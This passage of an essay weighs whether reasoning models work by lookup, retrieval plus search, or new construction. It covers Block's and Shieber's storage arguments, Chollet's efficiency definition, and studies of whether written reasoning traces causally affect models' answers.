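A stronger objection is that the lookup table would be too large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, but that reply doesn't help anyone who claims that a real model works by lookup.

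Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could keep going:

longest conversation in seconds = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ bits of conversation per second

Speech at 200 words a minute, with about 5 bits of information per word, carries 16.7 bits per second. Each extra second of speech therefore multiplies the necessary storage by about 100,000. If the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, which is far smaller than an atom, and had to be compact enough for signals to travel through it in time, it could last about 27 seconds. With a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine one mile in radius could last about 5.6 seconds. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber stresses that his argument assumes only the laws of physics.

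A similar calculation works for ARC. A puzzle with two demonstration pairs and one test input, all on three-by-three grids, has 45 cells. With ten colours, there are 10⁴⁵ ways to fill them. Most follow no sensible rule, but even if only one in 10²⁰ did, a complete table would need 10²⁵ entries for puzzles of this size alone.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot identify a system's mechanism, but it can rule out pure lookup if the system can answer far more questions than it has room to store answers for. Such a system must work out its answers from something smaller, and one way to do that is to combine a limited stock of operations. Retrieval plus search works this way, so the storage limit does not rule it out.

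Block anticipates a repair, based on Newell and Simon's work, that would call behaviour intelligent only if the system avoids an explosion in the amount of search. He answers that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine.

### Could any result refute the account?

Plato held that people who seem to learn something new are recalling it from a previous existence. No discovery could refute this, since every discovery would count as another recollection. The retrieval-plus-search account is also impossible to refute if its defenders can decide what counts as a "stored piece" after seeing the result.

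| Meaning of "stored piece" | What the account then forbids |
|---|---|
| A complete procedure for solving the problem | Any solution that no single stored procedure provides |
| A known technique or operation | Any solution that needs a technique missing from the training data |
| An elementary step, such as a rule of logic or a single word | Nothing |

If the retrieved pieces are complete procedures, the account reduces to retrieval alone, and the results on renamed planning puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 already count heavily against it. If they are elementary steps, the account is true of every proof, because mathematicians also use familiar words and rules of logic. The account is both plausible and open to refutation only if the pieces are techniques, which are larger than elementary steps but smaller than complete procedures. Its defenders would then have to say in advance which techniques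 were available.

They would also have to specify limits on what the search can do. Blind search cannot find long proofs, so the account already relies on learned judgment about which combinations are promising. If that judgment can be arbitrarily good, the account is again compatible with any result.

One remedy is to specify how the judgment works. If it depends on a problem's resemblance to those seen in training, a model should succeed less often on less familiar problems, even when they take the same number of steps. A system that did equally well on the least familiar problems would refute this version. The measure of resemblance must not depend on whether the model succeeds, as with Chollet's condition of good coverage. Outsiders, however, seldom know what a commercial model was trained on.

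The rival hypothesis, that models construct new ideas, has to meet the same standard, because someone determined to find novelty can call any unexpected combination a new idea, just as a determined skeptic can find a precedent for almost anything.

### Efficiency as a different criterion

Chollet's definition of intelligence can be applied without deciding which pieces are new. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent, whether or not it gained the skill by combining stored pieces.

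Several successful systems look weak by this standard. NVARC's model needed millions of training samples, and o3's larger run used tens of millions of tokens on each puzzle. People solve such puzzles in a few minutes or less without having practised on anything similar. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, reports that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Systems with equal scores can therefore have very different abilities, in Chollet's sense.

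The most recent ARC test measures only part of this. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that efficiency could include data, time, computation and risk, but that the designers chose to combine them into a single measure, the number of actions a player needs in a new environment. This makes people and machines easy to compare, but it leaves out practice before the test. Two players who each master a new game in 100 actions get the same score, even if one had played ten similar games and the other ten million. By Chollet's original definition, the first player is much more efficient. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts therefore do not show how efficiently it learned.

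The tasks that the measure covers also matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

Low efficiency is not evidence that models fail to reason. A mathematician who needs ten years to find a proof has still reasoned, and a slow learner may eventually have an original idea. Sceptics can more precisely claim that models need far more data or computation than people to reach the same skill. Developers could help test this claim by publishing what their models were trained on.

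### Do the intermediate tokens carry the search?

If a reasoning model solves problems by search, the obvious place to look for it is in the model's intermediate tokens, where it seems to propose ideas, test them and start again. To test whether the content of these tokens matters, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Semantics*) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30-cell mazes.

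The training text came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to examine and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. It logs each step, so a program can check whether the log, or trace, follows the algorithm's rules and leads to the stated path. No program can check the rambling text of a commercial model this way.

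One model was trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. A second was trained on the same mazes and paths, but each trace came from a different maze. A third was trained on the paths without traces.

| Training text | New mazes of the training type | Caves with loops | Valid traces among correct answers, training type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | no trace |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 0% | 97.7% |
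| Trace from another maze, and correct path | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

Learning to write a trace helped greatly, even when the trace was for a different maze. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces and 99.5% for the one trained on swapped traces, though still none of the swapped-trace model's correct answers had a valid trace. In a second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised the correct-trace model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

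Accuracy fell when only some of the traces came from other mazes, and recovered when nearly all of them did. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent format matters more than correct content. They also found that a model trained on correct traces did not fully learn the algorithm. On problems longer than any in its training, its accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only about half of its correct answers had valid traces.

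Trace length was also an unreliable sign of effort. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for an empty grid, which A* would solve almost at once.

These were small models trained on one artificial task. The researchers describe their results with a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model as largely consistent, but they acknowledge that its unknown pretraining data is a major confounder. The maze experiments show that a model can benefit from writing irrelevant text, but they don't show that the text large reasoning models write is irrelevant.

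Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the text affects the answer in a model with ordinary pretraining. They cut off its reasoning after each token and made it answer at once. Their measure of causal importance is

CIR = average over all cut-off points of D(p at the cut-off, p with the full text)

where p is the probability of the model's final answer and D is a measure of distance that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model is already 90% likely to give its final answer before it writes anything, and stays there, CIR is zero. If the answer becomes likely only near the end, CIR is high.

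They also measured sufficiency. After removing the answer from the text, they asked a second model to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without. The text counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B by RLVR on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix operations and small logic puzzles. During training, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to write. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly scored about 5 percentage points higher on average than the one that wrote out its reasoning. On the other tasks, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points.

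Training can make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. For eight tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency were both near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate worked reasoning from a stronger model. After 64 examples and further RLVR, causal importance rose to about 0.4. Larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Directly rewarding causal importance or sufficiency improved both measures without lowering accuracy. When a model's answers don't depend on its written reasoning, the cause may be that its training didn't reward using it.

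Text that makes no sense to a reader may still help a model compute, because each token gives the network another pass over the problem, with access to the results of earlier passes. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such text may help, and add that models might do even better if their intermediate steps did not have to be words. In the maze experiment, the model trained on swapped traces found correct paths through more than four-fifths of the new mazes. It cannot have copied those paths from the irrelevant traces, so it must have worked them out from the positions of the walls. The experiment does not show whether the extra passes helped or whether training on traces had improved the network in some other way.

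There is little direct evidence of useful computation behind the text a model writes as it reasons. The best evidence so far comes from the study of QwQ-32B on renamed Blocksworld puzzles, where the text accompanied a change inside the network that helped solve the problem, whether or not each sentence was a valid step.

These findings are a problem for sceptics as well as for people who take a model's written reasoning to be a record of its thought. Chollet described o3 as searching through possible chains of thought. But if a model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasoning, as Qwen2.5-3B's was on many tasks, a search through written ideas cannot explain its success. A sceptic would have to attribute its success on those tasks to retrieval alone or say that the search happens inside the network, where researchers have only begun to look for it.
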